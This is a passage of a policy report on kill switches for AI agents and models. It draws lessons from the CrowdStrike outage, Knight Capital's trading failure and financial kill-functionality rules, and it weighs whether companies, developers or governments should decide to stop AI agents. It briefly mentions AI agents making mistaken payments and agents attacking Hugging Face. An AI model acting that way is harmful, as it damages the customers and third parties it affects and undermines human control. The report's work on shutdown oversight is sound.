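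An ordinary program usually just closes when it hits this error, but CrowdStrike's sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too. The sensor loads early when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again at each restart and staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but repairs took much longer. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, about 99% of sensors were online again.

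CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and added a check that prevents the sensor from reading past the end of its list. It also gave customers more control over when and where they receive these files, and began releasing them in stages, starting with a small group of machines and continuing only if no problem appears. The staged release is meant to make another worldwide mistake less likely, but it delays protection for machines in the later stages, because CrowdStrike uses the files to respond quickly to new attacks.

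A similar mistake could one day stop AI agents. CrowdStrike says its identity service can revoke an agent's access automatically. If it sent every customer a detection rule that wrongly flagged a popular coding agent as malicious, that agent could lose access at thousands of companies within minutes. This would do less harm than the 2024 outage, because the computers would keep working and administrators could restore access remotely. Customers should still ask whether CrowdStrike releases such rules in stages.

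The outage is much weaker evidence against a switch that each customer operates. If the insurer's administrator blocks a model by mistake, other companies' agents keep running. A government order to a developer is more like the 2024 update, because one mistake would affect every customer.

The outage shows why a customer needs a second way to stop its agents. CrowdStrike's sensor cannot stop an agent on a server where the sensor is no longer running. The insurer could still cancel the agent's credentials if the system that issues them does not depend on CrowdStrike.

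### Who would lose service if a leading model stopped

ChatGPT's user numbers give the best idea of how many people a shutdown could affect. OpenAI's Adam Fry said in early November that the service had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. Each of them uses it at least once a week, so it must average at least 170 million users a day, and probably many more.

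DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users, and that more than nine million paying business users relied on it for work in February. OpenAI says people ask ChatGPT about 20% as many search-like questions as they ask Google.

If OpenAI's whole service stopped for 18 days, as Anthropic's two models did in June, nearly all of its 1.2 billion weekly users would notice. An order to stop one model would probably affect fewer people, because OpenAI could move many of them to another model, and the American bill provides for backup systems. Most individuals could also switch to a rival chatbot within minutes.

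Companies would find it harder to switch. The insurer wrote its claims agent's instructions and tests for one model, and would need to check that a replacement did not approve the wrong claims. Meanwhile, policyholders, who are not counted as users of the model, would wait longer for their money. A company that had cut its claims staff after adopting the agent could not easily bring them back to cover two weeks.

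AI services already have short interruptions. Kanchwala reported in *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India* that a fault on 24 August 2026 affected Anthropic's chatbot, its programming interface and two of its agent products at the same time. Another disruption on 29 September lasted about two hours, according to NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026*. NoCrash, which sells monitoring, says that companies with automated work often learn of an outage from a customer's complaint or a backlog of failed tasks.

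Most companies can probably cope with a two-hour interruption, but they may not cope with one that lasts two weeks. In a long shutdown, millions of customers would move to rival developers, which might not have enough computing power to serve them all. The rivals' models could then become slow or unavailable too.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated its failure and described it in detail in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

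In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once turned that function on.

The old function divided a customer's order into many smaller ones and originally stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares and did not retest the function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, the function kept sending new orders to the market even after Knight had filled the originals.

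Knight turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Undoing these trades cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the program ran. Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to KSL's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch*. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) says the losses nearly bankrupted the firm.

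Knight had warnings and could have disconnected its system. Before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from.

Knight's technical staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers fail in the same way. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. OpenAI's staff had no similar rule in June 2026.

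Software could have stopped the trading much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were collecting, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have stopped the program almost immediately.

### How sure someone should be before stopping

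Whoever holds a switch has to compare the cost of using it with the harm it might prevent. Stopping makes financial sense if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the danger is real, exceeds its cost. Dividing the cost by the harm gives the chance above which a stop is worth its cost. The table uses invented figures.

| Decision | Cost of the stop | Harm it prevents if the danger is real | Minimum chance of real danger |
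|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one of the insurer's claims agents for an hour | $1,000 | $100,000 | 1% |
| Block the model across the insurer for an hour | $30,000 | $100,000 | 30% |
| Stop a popular model nationwide for a day | $500 million | $50 billion | 1% |
| Stop the same model for 18 days | $9 billion | $50 billion | 18% |

The first two rows show why a precise switch is useful. An insurer that can stop just one agent should do so even when 99 alarms out of 100 are false, but it needs much better evidence if it can only block the whole model.

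For a government, the length of the stop matters most. A one-day stop might be reasonable on weak evidence if the possible harm is great enough. Officials need a stronger case to keep the model offline for 18 days, unless the danger also grows. They should usually have better evidence by then, because they will have had more time to investigate.

A stop may also prevent only part of the harm. If attackers could continue half of their attack with another model, the minimum chance would double to 2% for a day and 36% for 18 days.

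Money is a poor measure of harm when lives are at risk, and both shutting a model down and leaving it running may endanger lives. One hospital might depend on the same model that criminals are using to attack another. But most lost service returns when the model restarts, while a death or a leaked medical record can't be undone. This is a good reason to shut the model down briefly when the evidence is evenly balanced.

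### Trading rules put the switch in the firm's hands

Knight already had a legal duty to prevent this kind of failure. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and it had applied to Knight since July 2011. The rule requires brokers to block mistaken orders and orders above preset limits. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) generally requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control".

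A broker can use another company's tools only if it keeps this control. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that the broker may not simply trust what the supplier says about the tools. The broker's chief executive must also certify each year that its controls comply with the rule.

Knight had no working switch despite the duty. Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, without considering what would happen if the program that sent its orders failed. In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. The fear of losing money was a far stronger incentive than the fine, but it had not led Knight to put adequate controls in place.

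Supervisors still find similar weaknesses. *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists firms that relied on a supplier's controls without understanding how they worked. An AI law based on these rules should therefore require realistic drills as well as a signed certificate.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they use. Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader or client, was responsible for each order.

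ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm must be able to withdraw all of its orders, or any group of them, with a single decision, though it does not need one physical button. It also recommends gradual procedures, because withdrawing everything at once could disrupt the market.

The same principle applies when a firm uses a supplier's trading software. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says the firm should be able to suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent. The briefing is not binding, but it addresses a common situation. The law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that unregulated companies increasingly build trading algorithms and sell them to regulated firms.

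Cancelling unexecuted orders would have helped Knight very little, because its program kept sending new ones and millions had already led to trades. Automatic limits would have been more useful, and European firms must also have these, including limits on order size and on how often an algorithm can repeat a trade. ESMA says traders should not be able to override the strictest limits by themselves.

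### What similar rules could do for AI agents

A law could require companies to be able to stop any agent that makes payments or handles confidential data. The insurer would need to be able to stop one agent, a group or all of them with a single decision, as a European trading firm must. It would also have to trace each action to an agent and the person that agent was working for.

CrowdStrike's gateway block alone would not have met this standard at launch. A vendor that hosts an agent for the insurer would have to provide an off switch that the insurer could use without asking the vendor's staff.

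Automatic limits would probably prevent more harm than the switch. In the earlier example, the insurer's claims agent started 40 mistaken payments in 40 minutes. A limit of 20 payments an hour would have blocked half of them before anyone noticed the problem. Staff could approve a higher limit on busy days.

These duties would cover the many companies the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out. They would also let the company decide when to stop an agent, so an official could not use that power against a political opponent.

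### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

The comparison works best when the company that controls an agent also suffers most of the damage. Knight bore an enormous loss from its trades, so its managers had a strong reason to stop them. Some other investors also got worse prices because of the trades. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

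OpenAI had less reason to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because much of the damage fell on Hugging Face. Likewise, the insurer could wait too long if its customers would bear $90,000 of the $100,000 loss in the table. If it considered only its own money, it would wait until the chance of real danger reached 10%, not 1%. Making companies pay for the harm their agents do to others would help correct this, provided the victims could identify the responsible company and it had enough money.

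In trading, an exchange or similar venue also sits between the firm and the market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a venue to limit how many orders each member can send per second and to have monitoring that produces alerts within five seconds. Even if a member's staff are confused, as Knight's were, the venue can suspend the member on its own initiative or at a regulator's request, and then cancel the member's unexecuted orders.

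Most agents have no similar checkpoint between them and the outside world. The insurer's agent can email one company and pay another without both actions going through the same one. The insurer's AI gateway handles only traffic with models, and the insurer controls it, so it offers no independent protection.

The developer of a hosted model is the nearest equivalent to a trading venue. It receives requests from all its customers and can suspend an account that appears dangerous. But it may not see what a command did on the customer's computer, and no simple limit on price or volume will identify a harmful email. It also cannot independently check its own internal agents.

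Finally, a trading firm can cancel all its orders because they exist only at the venues it uses. The developer of an open-weight model can't shut down downloaded copies, and a criminal who runs one will ignore a duty to install a switch.

### Who should decide

The company using an agent should normally decide first whether to stop it, because the company knows what the agent is doing and can restart it quickly. It should name someone who can stop the agent at any hour without asking the manager whose project would suffer. That person should stop the agent first and look for the cause afterwards.

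The company should also promise not to punish anyone for a reasonable false alarm, because staff will otherwise tend to wait too long. Employees will hear complaints the same day if they stop the claims desk by mistake, but they may never hear about the harm if they wait for more evidence.

When the same problem appears at many customers or in the developer's own tests, the developer should decide whether to shut the system down. Since a shutdown could cost it a lot of revenue, it should commit in advance to pausing after certain warnings. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts is a good example. A law could require rules like this and let outside inspectors check that developers follow them.

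If a system endangers other people and the company that could stop it refuses to, a government should decide whether to shut it down. A government is unlikely to understand a new failure and issue an order within 45 minutes, so this power is best suited to dangers that last for days or longer. Officials should begin with the narrowest measure likely to work.

If stopping a whole model is necessary, the first order could expire after 72 hours unless a judge extended it. The judge might need to grant a short extension while investigators finished their work, since a dangerous model could otherwise return to service too soon.
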